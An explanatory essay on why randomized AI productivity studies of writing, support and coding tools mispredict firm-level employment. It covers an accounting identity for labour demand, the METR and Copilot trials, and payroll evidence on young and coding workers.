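# Why task-level AI productivity studies mispredict firm-level employment

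## How a faster task can change the number of people a firm employs

Economists have measured how much faster people work with generative AI tools, which produce text, code or summaries on request. They have mostly used uplift studies, which compare people who do a task with AI and people who do it without, usually assigned at random. The result is a task speedup, meaning the fall in time or the rise in output per hour on that one task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI's capabilities and risks, puts the typical gain at 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces.

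If AI lets programmers write 25% more code per hour, a firm can get the same code from 20% fewer hours, because 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. It doesn't follow that the firm needs 20% fewer programmers. That forecast assumes that programmers do nothing but write code and that the firm wants no more software than it had before, and neither assumption is safe.

The economists who ran some of the best-known studies did not make this forecast. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who studied customer-support agents, wrote that *Generative AI at Work* (2025) was "not designed to shed light on the aggregate employment or wage effects" of these tools. They added that firms might respond to more productive novices by hiring more of them. Whitney Zhang, who ran an experiment on writing with ChatGPT, told MIT News that wages and employment would depend on many other factors, on which her paper had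 no evidence.

Forecasters and executives have been readier to convert productivity gains into job losses. In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), the economists Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong calculated that 2.5% of US employment would be at risk if today's uses of AI spread across the economy and cut jobs "proportionally to efficiency gains". Their main forecast instead applies the historical relationship between productivity gains and job loss, according to Fortune (2026). They expect AI to raise labour productivity by 15%, which would remove about 13% of jobs if output stayed the same, but they put displacement at 6–7%. Their estimates under other assumptions range from 3% to 14%, so 13% is near the top. Displacement also includes people who lose a job and soon find another, so it does not translate directly into smaller firms.

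Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in 2025 to expect a smaller corporate workforce as AI made the company more efficient. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, credited AI coding tools with a 30% rise in productivity and said the company would hire no new engineers that year, according to ITdaily's *Salesforce stops hiring engineers after AI productivity boost*.

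Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, later described its number of engineers, about 15,000, as "mostly flat", ITPro reported. A cut proportional to their productivity gain would have left roughly 11,500. Salesforce had meanwhile shrunk its customer-support staff from 9,000 to 5,000. *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says AI won't kill entry-level jobs* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the company was also recruiting more salespeople because demand had grown, and hiring 1,000 new graduates and interns. These explanations are Benioff's own, and nobody knows how many engineers Salesforce would have employed without the AI tools.

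### Tasks, jobs and headcount

A task is a single activity with a recognisable result, such as fixing a bug or answering a complaint. A job is the set of tasks an employer gives to one person. AI can take over a task entirely, or it can help the worker do it faster. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) point out in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* that economic models of AI have mostly dealt with machines replacing workers on tasks, although growing evidence shows people using AI as an aid.

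Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. It is popular largely because researchers can estimate it from job descriptions alone. But a high score does not establish that a firm will adopt AI, that it will use AI for a particular task, or that a worker will lose a job. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) makes this point at some length.

Headcount is a stock, the number of people a firm employs at a given moment. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its *Data Definitions*, counts everyone on the payroll who worked or received pay in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. Hires and separations are flows, which the Bureau adds up over the whole month. Separations include layoffs, quits and retirements, so a firm can shrink without dismissing anyone if it doesn't replace people who leave.

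### Why experiments on workers do not count jobs

A randomized trial is the clearest way to learn what AI does. Researchers assign the tool by chance, so people with and without it are alike on average in everything else. Any later difference between the groups, beyond what luck would produce, is an effect of the tool. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom received an AI assistant built into their email, documents and meetings. Regular users spent 31% less time on email.

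A trial like this cannot show whether the firms needed fewer people. Each firm had workers with the assistant and workers without it, so there were no separate headcounts to compare. Each firm could also buy no more than 300 licences, enough for only a small fraction of its staff. To measure an effect on headcount, researchers would have to give AI to some firms and withhold it from others. Raymond and Dillon (2026) observe in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* that this is generally infeasible.

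Economists usually compare adopters, meaning firms that have begun to use or pay for AI, with firms that have not. The standard method is difference-in-differences. If adopters grow from an average of 100 employees to 110 over two years while other firms grow from 100 to 106, the researcher attributes the extra 4 employees to AI. The method removes the effects of anything that hits both groups equally, such as a recession. It assumes that, without AI, the two groups would have grown in parallel.

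Firms that adopt AI would often have grown at a different rate from other firms even without it. Firms choose whether to adopt, and those that do tend to differ from the rest beforehand, a problem known as selection. If adopters had already been growing by 4 employees more than other firms, and AI had no effect, comparing the two groups would still give an estimated effect of 4 employees. In Raymond and Dillon's data, early adopters of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot were hiring more workers each month before the product went on sale. Selection can also hide job losses if thriving firms adopt first and their growth offsets the cuts.

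### The arithmetic of a faster task

Whatever the method, the thing to explain is the same, and a simple identity sets it out. Raymond and Dillon use it for technical workers, but it fits any group of employees. Let T be the total amount of work the firm does, m the share of that work it gives to the group, and a the amount of work one member of the group completes per hour. The hours of labour the firm uses from the group are then

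L = m × T ÷ a

and taking logarithms turns this into a sum of changes:

Δ ln L = Δ ln T + Δ ln m − Δ ln a

The change in labour used equals the change in output (the scale term), plus the shift of tasks towards or away from these workers (reallocation), minus the change in their productivity. Changes are expressed in logarithms so that the terms add up exactly, and small log changes are close to percentage changes. The equation holds by definition, so it predicts nothing without values for the terms on the right. Payroll data measure only the left-hand side.

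Suppose a firm has 100 engineers who spend 40% of their time writing code. Raymond and Dillon put coding at 47% of the work that software engineers describe in their own job histories, so 40% is plausible. AI now raises the code an engineer writes per hour by 25%. A unit of output that used to take one hour included 0.40 hours of coding, which now takes 0.40 ÷ 1.25 = 0.32 hours. The other work, such as design meetings, reviews and talks with customers, still takes 0.60 hours, so the unit now takes 0.92 hours.

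So a 25% task speedup raises productivity across the engineer's whole job by 8.7% (1 ÷ 0.92). The number of engineers the firm needs then depends on how much more it produces. The table assumes that engineers keep the same share of the firm's work, which sets the reallocation term to zero.

| Change in output | Scale term | Productivity term | Change in labour (log) | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
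| None | 0 | −0.083 | −0.083 | 92 |
| Up 8.7% | +0.083 | −0.083 | 0 | 100 |
| Up 12% | +0.113 | −0.083 | +0.030 | 103 |

The naive inference gives 80 engineers. Most of the gap between 80 and 92 comes from ignoring the other 60% of the job, which a forecaster can correct with a decent description of engineers' work. The gap between 92 and 103 is harder to correct because it depends on how much more customers buy when software gets cheaper. Economists call this the price elasticity of demand, and an experiment on engineers cannot measure it.

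By April 2026, Goldman Sachs economists had begun counting both the jobs that AI replaces and the jobs added when AI makes a product cheaper and people buy more of it. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) reports a net loss of about 16,000 jobs a month from US payroll growth over the previous year.

### Where a forecast can go wrong

The example firm is enough to show four different mistakes, and a forecast can make one without the others.

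A prediction based only on the task speedup can get the direction of the employment change wrong. In this example, with the same AI tool and the same speedup, the firm needs fewer engineers than before if output grows by less than 8.7%, and more if it grows by more than that.

A prediction can get the direction of a change in employment right and still get its size wrong. Besides the dilution from 25% to 8.7%, workers may not use the time they save to produce more. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of Korean workers and found that generative AI cut working time by 3.8%, but that the time saved had almost no correlation with changes in workers' output. Workers mostly took the gain as leisure on the job. If the 100 engineers do the same, the firm produces the same output with the same 100 people, and the predicted saving of eight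 engineers does not happen. The survey relies on self-reports, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but workers could plausibly do this in any office where managers cannot see how long a task takes.

Headcount changes only through hiring and separations, so a firm can take time to reach the size it wants. Suppose 12 of the 100 engineers leave voluntarily each year, and the firm normally hires 12 to replace them. Output stays flat, and the firm wants to get down to 92 engineers. If it stops hiring, it gets there in eight months. If it cuts hiring to 9 a year, it takes two years and eight months. After the first year of the slower course, hiring has fallen 25%, but headcount has fallen only from 100 to 97. Both measurements are correct, but ordinary fluctuation could easily hide the change in headcount. A forecast of 92 would look wrong at that point, though the firm might still reach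 it.

The change in headcount can also fall unevenly across workers. Suppose 40 of the engineers are junior and 60 are senior and, to simplify, that an hour from either is worth the same. With output flat, the firm needs 92 people. It could cut juniors and seniors in proportion. Or the seniors could use AI to do coding they used to hand down, in which case the firm keeps all 60 of them and needs only 32 juniors. Junior employment then falls by 20%, compared with 8% for the firm overall. In the identity, the juniors' share of the firm's work falls from 40% to about 35%. This outcome can't be inferred from the task speedup, because the firm could have made the same choice even if juniors had gained more from AI than seniors on every coding task.

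Economists and managers have offered four main explanations of how a faster task affects the number of people a firm employs. The simplest is that firms sell about as much as before, so they need fewer staff and cut their wage bill. The second is that cheaper output instead attracts enough new sales to keep the workers busy, or to require more of them. The third is that bottlenecks, steps that AI does not speed up, limit how much the whole process can produce, so little of the gain on one task reaches the finished product. The fourth is that reorganisation is slow, and headcount barely moves until a firm has redesigned its roles, approvals and teams to use the saved time.

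These effects can all occur in the same firm at the same time. According to Benioff, Salesforce needed fewer people in support and more in sales.

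## What the experiments with AI assistants measured

All four explanations begin with a faster task, so the size of the speedup matters. Researchers have measured it for writing, customer support, programming and general office work. Most of the tools they tested are now out of date, so the numbers are best read as historical. Researchers still use the same experimental designs, which limit what anyone can conclude about headcount.

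### Writing and customer support

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals online in early 2023, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each did two 20-to-30-minute writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it on the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had to register for something. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

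On the second task, the group without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average. The group with ChatGPT took 11 minutes less, or 40% less time, and its grades were 18% higher. Writers who had done badly on the first task improved most in quality. Most people who used ChatGPT pasted in its text and changed little or nothing.

Noy and Zhang expected smaller gains in real jobs. Their tasks fitted into a short prompt and called for generic, persuasive writing, with no need for precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Two weeks after the experiment, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

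*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced a GPT-3-based assistant that made suggestions during chats. Agents were free to ignore the suggestions. The company gave the tool to different agents at different times. Because this staggered rollout was not a randomized trial, the study used difference-in-differences, comparing agents who had the tool with agents who were still waiting for it.

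Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. The less skilled gained about 30%, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Some of the gain lasted when the assistant was out of service, so agents had probably learned from it. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, agents who had AI help in the opening stage of a chat also kept responding faster in later stages, where the assistant was no longer available.

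In the 2023 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that agents with the assistant were more likely to stay in their jobs. With fewer departures to replace, a firm like this one could hire fewer people and still keep its team the same size.

### Code completion at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave GitHub Copilot to randomly selected developers before the rest. The trials began between September 2022 and October 2023, when Copilot suggested code as a developer typed but could not carry out a whole task alone.

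The researchers counted pull requests, which are packages of code changes that a developer submits for a colleague to check before the changes join the main program. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests per week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Output in this job is very uneven, and developers at Microsoft completed no pull requests in 63% of weeks.

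The 26% gain applies only to developers who used the tool. In the first two weeks of the Microsoft trial, only 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up, and it took two reminder emails to raise the figure to 42.5%. Across the three companies, 30–40% of the engineers never tried it. If a third of a team doesn't use the tool and the rest gain 26%, the team as a whole gains about 17%, so a forecast that applies the 26% to the entire workforce overstates the gain.

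At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues found that recent hires and developers in junior posts completed clearly more work with Copilot, while senior and long-serving developers showed no significant gain. This matches the pattern in customer support, although the developers' work, unlike the support agents', varied with rank.

### Office workers at 66 firms

Dillon and colleagues studied a wider range of occupations. Their trial ran between September 2023 and October 2024 and tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate product from GitHub Copilot. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft. Software logs recorded how long people spent on email, meetings and documents over six months, but not the content or quality of their work.

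Regular users spent 31% less time on email, a saving of 3.6 hours a week. Averaged over everyone who received a licence, including those who rarely used it, the saving was 1.3 hours, or about 3% of a 40-hour week. Nearly a quarter of those 1.3 hours came from time outside normal working hours. That part of the saving gave employees more free time but does not let a firm employ fewer salaried staff.

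Meetings took as long as before, even though workers used the AI more in meetings than anywhere else. Workers replied to about as many email conversations and finished about as many documents as before. Documents with several authors were ready roughly 25% sooner when the main author used the AI regularly, but single-author documents were not.

Dillon and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether a change needs other people's agreement. Workers can change how they handle their own email, but shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to accept new habits. The typical worker in the trial had only one close colleague with the tool. Workers with more such colleagues did not behave very differently, but even on their teams only 37% of close colleagues had it, so the trial could not show what a team would do if everyone had the tool.

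### METR's trials with experienced developers

Pull requests are an awkward measure of output because a developer using AI might write longer code that does the same thing, or split one piece of work into several pull requests. Cui and colleagues argue that each organisation has stable habits about how big a pull request should be, which is plausible over a few months of using autocomplete.

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, avoided the problem by fixing the work in advance. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to list work needed on software they maintained, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. The 246 tasks averaged two hours each. The developers had worked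 on their projects for five years on average, and the projects typically contained more than a million lines of code. When allowed to use AI, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Screen recordings showed that they spent less time writing code and looking things up, as a share of the total, and more time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

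Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code very well, so the AI had little to add. The projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how the code worked. The developers were also too optimistic about when AI would help. The researchers warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might speed people up a lot.

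METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers were using agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole programming task by themselves. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on completion time in either group.

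METR does not trust these estimates. More developers declined to take part because they were unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because a coin flip might force them to do the work without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran an agent in the background while doing something else could not easily say how long a task had taken.

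Randomization doesn't correct for developers' choices about which tasks to submit, because tasks are randomized only after they are submitted. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on half of them and 60% on the other half, for an average saving of 32.5%. If the developer holds back 25 of the tasks with the large saving, the average saving on the remaining 75 is about 23%. The trial would measure that average correctly, but it would understate the saving across the developer's whole job.

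Missing developers and missing tasks both push the estimate down, so METR (2026) called it a likely lower bound. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but described its data as "only very weak evidence" on the size of the increase. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the released data and found a 6% speedup across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour. A deliberately generous guess about the missing tasks and developers raised the overall figure to about 20%, but nobody has data on the missing work.

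### A randomized trial with coding agents

The newest randomized result comes from a trial that Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, began in March 2026 with academic social scientists who did quantitative research and did not yet use coding agents regularly. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that 400 of them, chosen at random, received Claude Code free for two months. Over six months, they started 14% more empirical projects than the control group.

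Scientists given Claude Code did not finish significantly more papers. The number submitted or posted rose by 3.5%, with an interval from a 6.4% fall to a 14.5% rise, according to *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026). Six months is short for academic research, and the additional projects may still become papers. So far, the gain is large at the stage that involves most of the coding and close to zero for finished papers.

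The trial also provides rare direct evidence of selection effects. Anthropic separately followed 248 researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents, and they posted 27% more papers than people who had not. A study without randomization might have attributed that whole difference to the tool.

### Putting the numbers on one scale

Researchers report these results in different units, which forecasters often mix up. A 40% fall in the time a task takes is a much bigger effect than a 40% rise in output per hour. If a task takes 0.6 of the time it used to, a worker can do 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times as many in an hour, a 67% rise. The table converts each result into both units. The conversion for the Copilot trials assumes that developers worked the same number of hours each week.

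| Study | Work and tool | Time per unit of work | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Short writing tasks, GPT-3.5 | −40% | +67% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Customer chats, GPT-3-based assistant | −13% | +15% |
| Cui and colleagues | Pull requests, early GitHub Copilot | −21% | +26% |
| Dillon and colleagues | Email, regular users of Microsoft 365 Copilot | −31% | +45% |
| Becker and colleagues, 2025 | Work on familiar code, early-2025 tools | +19% | −16% |
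| Becker and colleagues, 2026, returning developers | The same kind of work, late-2025 tools | −18% | +22% |
| Becker and colleagues, 2026, new recruits | More varied projects, late-2025 tools | −4% | +4% |

Even on one scale, the rows measure different units of work, such as pull requests, resolved complaints and graded press releases, which cannot be converted into one another. Measures also vary within a single occupation. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a review of research on AI coding assistants, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study used about five. They concluded that the assistants can help, but that the evidence does not support one simple conclusion for every setting.

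### What a trial inside a firm holds fixed

These studies estimate how an AI assistant changes the work one person completes per hour, which is a in the identity L = m × T ÷ a. They usually cover only some of the tasks in a job, and they keep nearly everything else the same for people with and without the assistant.

In these experiments, job content stays the same because workers keep their existing duties or do tasks the researcher chose. In the three Copilot trials, developers with the tool had the same roles as those without it. Headcount stays the same because both groups are on the same payroll. The firm sells the same product at the same price, whichever employee worked on it. Most colleagues work as before because few have the tool.

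A little algebra shows why a larger sample of workers would not help. Write the output of worker i as

yᵢ = bᵢ + g × Dᵢ + F

Here bᵢ is what the worker would produce without AI, and Dᵢ is 1 for workers with the tool and 0 for the rest. g is the gain workers get from having the tool themselves, and F is every change that reaches all the workers because their firm has adopted AI. Randomization makes the average of bᵢ about equal in the two groups, so subtracting the average output of workers without the tool from that of workers with it leaves about g, and F cancels out.

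Much of what decides employment is in F. If the firm passes its savings on to customers and orders rise by 10%, both the treatment and control groups handle the new orders, so the difference between the groups does not show the increase. If managers respond to the tool by freezing recruitment or merging two teams, that also affects both groups. A competitor that buys the same tool and cuts its prices takes sales from the whole firm. Even a trial large enough to estimate g perfectly would contain no information about these effects.

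Noy and Zhang wrote that employment would depend partly on how much demand grows as products get cheaper. They thought demand could grow a great deal for programming but perhaps less for advertising. Employment would also depend on which human skills go best with the tool. The speedup measured in their experiment is compatible with a firm producing its advertising with one senior manager directing ChatGPT or with ten juniors writing prompts and editing the results.

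The trials were also too short for most firms to redesign jobs. The companies Cui and colleagues studied gave everyone access after two to eight months, and Microsoft ended its comparison because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot.

Short trials can also miss changes in skill that could affect a worker's productivity years later. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a randomized trial with 52 developers, found that those with AI help scored lower on comprehension, except when they used it for explanations and did not hand over the work. The support agents, by contrast, seem to have learned from their assistant.

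### A sample of tasks that does not match the job

The studies also have weaknesses in how they measure the speedup itself, and these can bias a forecast in either direction. A simple forecast assumes that the firm's output stays the same, so a larger speedup always means fewer jobs. Such a forecast predicts too few jobs if a study overstates the speedup and too many if the study understates it.

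Laboratory tasks usually overstate the productivity gain from AI assistants. In one widely cited experiment, developers with Copilot were 56% faster at writing a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues object that the exercise is unlike most software work and that the models' training data probably included many similar programs. Noy and Zhang's writing tasks also suited ChatGPT unusually well. A forecaster still has to average the gain over the whole job. At the example firm, a 25% gain in coding became 8.7% across an engineer's whole job. A forecast that skips this step predicts far too few jobs.

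Trials can also understate how much AI helps. METR's second trial was missing many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so a forecast based on its estimates of 4% or 18% would probably predict too many jobs. METR's first trial left out everything developers do besides programming, and AI might be more or less useful for that other work.

Workers also change which tasks they do when AI makes some of them faster. A researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, and that nobody would have built without AI. Counting those days as time saved exaggerates the gain. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated how long the code in one of OpenAI's software projects would have taken to write without AI. It treats the result as an upper bound because the engineers would otherwise have built less, or built something different. A forecast that counts such work as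 labour saved will again predict too few jobs.

### Felt and measured speedup

Developers in METR's 2025 trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%. *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören* (Thomas, 2026), a German-language review of the trials, describes a three-week comparison of 106 developers at a large software company. The measured data showed no change, yet 84% of the developers reported positive changes in their daily work.

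One possible reason is that work with AI can feel easier without being quicker. Some developers in METR's study said it took less effort, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that the developers were trading speed for ease.

More recent self-reports are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also checked seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Only two had public work to inspect, and both had overstated the gain.

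Surveys have generally shown bigger gains than experiments, but most of the surveys are newer and cover better tools. Part of the difference may therefore come from improvements in the tools, though nobody yet knows how much.

A forecast based on how much faster workers feel AI makes them will tend to predict too few jobs. But managers also act on what they believe. If an executive accepts a reported 30% gain and stops hiring, headcount falls whether or not the gain is real. Over a year or so, the felt speedup could predict hiring better than the measured one, until the firm finds it has too few people for the work.

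### Work that lands on colleagues

Every pull request needs a reviewer, often a more senior developer. A trial that counts pull requests measures the writer's extra output but not the reviewer's extra hours. METR's measure is better because it includes the time developers spent revising their code after review, but it still leaves out the reviewer's time.

The error is larger when the reviewers are in the control group. Suppose 100 developers each complete 10 pull requests a month, and 50 of them are given AI. Those 50 now complete 12 each. The other 50 have more code to check and less time for their own, so they complete 9 each. The trial's comparison of 12 with 9 shows a 33% gain, but the firm's total has risen only 5%, from 1,000 to 1,050. A forecast based on the 33% would predict far too few jobs, especially for the senior people who do the reviewing.

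The evidence that this happens is observational and mixed. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared firms that adopted coding agents at different times and found that developers produced considerably more code, but reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers on projects that began using agents. Reviews on those projects became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same shift appeared in projects without agents, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in how people develop software.

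The two results are hard to reconcile. One may reflect conditions in companies and the other conditions in public projects, where reviewers have different obligations. If reviewers simply check less carefully, someone may have to fix the resulting faults later, and a trial lasting a few months would miss most of that work.

An AI assistant can also save time for its users' colleagues. Customers asked for a manager less often when support agents had the assistant, according to the technology-policy think tank ITIF's (2023) summary of the early version of that study. The agents' 15% gain does not include the managers' saved time, so a forecast based on the agents alone could predict slightly too many managers.

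## The case that firms will need fewer people

The simplest of the four explanations assumes that a firm has a limited amount of work to do. A payroll office issues one payslip per employee each month, and better software does not create more payslips. A support centre handles only the problems customers bring to it. If AI helps 100 agents resolve 15% more issues per hour, and customers have no more problems than before, 87 agents can do the work.

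For a firm like this, uplift studies correctly indicate the direction of the change in labor needed. A forecaster still has to average the speedup over the whole job, but the firm then needs fewer hours in proportion to the gain. The scale term in the identity is zero, leaving only the productivity term and any reassignment of work.

Reassignment could make things worse for junior staff. Firms usually give new recruits routine work that is easy to check, such as first drafts, simple bug fixes and standard queries. AI does much of this well, and a senior employee can check its output much as they would a junior's. Uplift studies in support and programming found the largest gains among less experienced workers. A tool that helps novices that much with routine work may soon be able to do it alone, even though such gains seem to make juniors better value.

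A firm with too many people can dismiss some or wait for some to leave. Dismissals bring severance pay, legal risk and bad feeling. Waiting costs little and lets managers shrink a team without announcing anything. They may start before AI has saved any time. Crane and Soto (2026) point out in *AI and Coder Employment* that a firm that expects AI to replace some of its labour soon may freeze hiring now, because recruiting and dismissing people both cost money.

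On this view, most of the effect will not appear in layoff counts, because the people who lose out are those the firm would otherwise have hired. Many of them are young, since older workers are more likely to have a job they can keep.

### Young workers in ADP's payroll records

The best-known evidence for this view comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms employing over 26 million people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records of millions of these workers, up to September 2025, to track employment by age and by how exposed each occupation was to AI. They sorted occupations into five exposure groups using GPT-4's ratings of how much a language model could help with each occupation's tasks.

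In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, which includes software developers and customer service representatives, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025, while employment of older workers rose by 6–9%.

These raw figures could reflect trouble at particular firms. If higher interest rates hurt software companies, young programmers would lose work with or without AI. So Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also compared more and less exposed jobs inside the same firm in the same month. Suppose a firm has 50 young workers in exposed jobs and 50 in less exposed ones. If a bad year shrinks both groups by 10%, the comparison shows no difference. If the exposed group shrinks to 38 and the other to 45, the exposed group is 16% smaller than if it had shrunk at the same rate as the other.

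"Canaries in the Coal Mine?" reports a 16% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22–25 in the most AI-exposed occupations, with much smaller and statistically insignificant estimates for older workers. The method controls for shocks that affect all of a firm's jobs equally, but not for those that fall harder on some jobs, as when a firm short of money cancels a software project but still needs its cleaners.

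Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also separated occupations by how people use AI in them, using Anthropic's data on a sample of conversations with its model Claude. Anthropic classifies these conversations by the work task involved and by whether the AI mostly does the task for the person or helps the person do it. As the fewer-people view predicts, young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI (automating uses) and grew where they mostly use it as a helper (augmenting uses).

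### The 2026 update

The 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen) extended the data to June 2026 and changed the headline number to 19%. By then, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen 11% since November 2022 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and risen 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). On this measure the gap was 15% in July 2025.

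The jobs disappeared because firms hired fewer people. Separation rates fell for young workers, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed jobs than in the least exposed ones. Layoffs would have raised these rates. Base pay hardly diverged. Total employment in the sample rose by 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4% across all ages, because young workers are less than a tenth of the sample.

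The evidence on automating uses held up fairly well. Employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds was about 10 points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automating use, or 8 points lower with newer usage data. The effect shrank steadily with age. The evidence on augmenting uses is weaker. These uses were associated with slightly higher employment for workers over 40, and the pattern for young workers is mixed in the newer data.

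The 16% figure has held up less well. The within-firm estimates changed after Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing occupation codes. In the first release of the study, in August 2025, the gap for the most exposed fifth was 11.7 log points, or about 11%. The same filters applied to the new data give 5.3 log points, with a p-value of 0.26, so chance could easily produce a gap that size. With looser filters that keep more small firms, the gap is 6.8 log points and statistically significant. The second most exposed fifth has a larger and steadier decline, between 10 and 13 log points in all these versions. This is awkward for the AI explanation, because the most exposed jobs would be expected to decline the most.

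The 19%, unlike the 16%, is not adjusted for what was happening at each firm. It therefore does not replace the 16%, and the difference between them does not show that AI's effect has grown.

In a separate comparison across occupations, employment of young workers grew 18 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to 9 points. The data cannot show which figure is right. The smaller one is right if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt graduates' prospects, and the larger one is right if graduates' jobs suffered because AI is good at what universities teach.

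ADP's clients are also not representative of the American economy. Between 2022 and 2024 the same gap was 13 points in the ADP sample but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was over 20 points in both. Part of the difference elsewhere may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Still, forecasters shouldn't apply the ADP figure to young workers in general.

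### Coders and freelancers

Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, studied total employment among coders, a group highly exposed to AI. They defined coders as workers in occupations where programming is an important skill, about 3.7% of American employment, and tracked them in the government's monthly household survey. Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1% a year afterwards.

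To test whether coding jobs slowed only because the industries that employ coders did, Crane and Soto estimated how many coders there would have been if coders had kept a constant share of each industry's jobs. Relative to that estimate, growth was still about 3 percentage points a year lower after ChatGPT. Starting from 5.8 million coders, a 3% shortfall each year for three years leaves about 5.3 million, so there would have been roughly 500,000 more coding jobs without the slowdown.

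Crane and Soto do not take this to mean that AI destroyed 500,000 jobs. Coder employment has kept growing, many would-be coders will have found other work, and AI may be moving some coding into other occupations. The result is also somewhat sensitive to the definition of a coder. When they broadened or narrowed it, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half lost statistical significance.

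The counterfactual also takes each industry's growth as given. If cheaper code helped software companies sell more and grow, the extra coding jobs would appear in both the actual and counterfactual series and cancel out. So the 3 points measure how far firms moved away from coders for a given industry size, and leave out any jobs AI created by making the industry larger.

Firms can also cut labour that never appears in their headcount. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment data from Ramp, an expense-management company, to track what thousands of firms spent on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr, and on the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work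 in the second quarter of 2022 bought none three years later.

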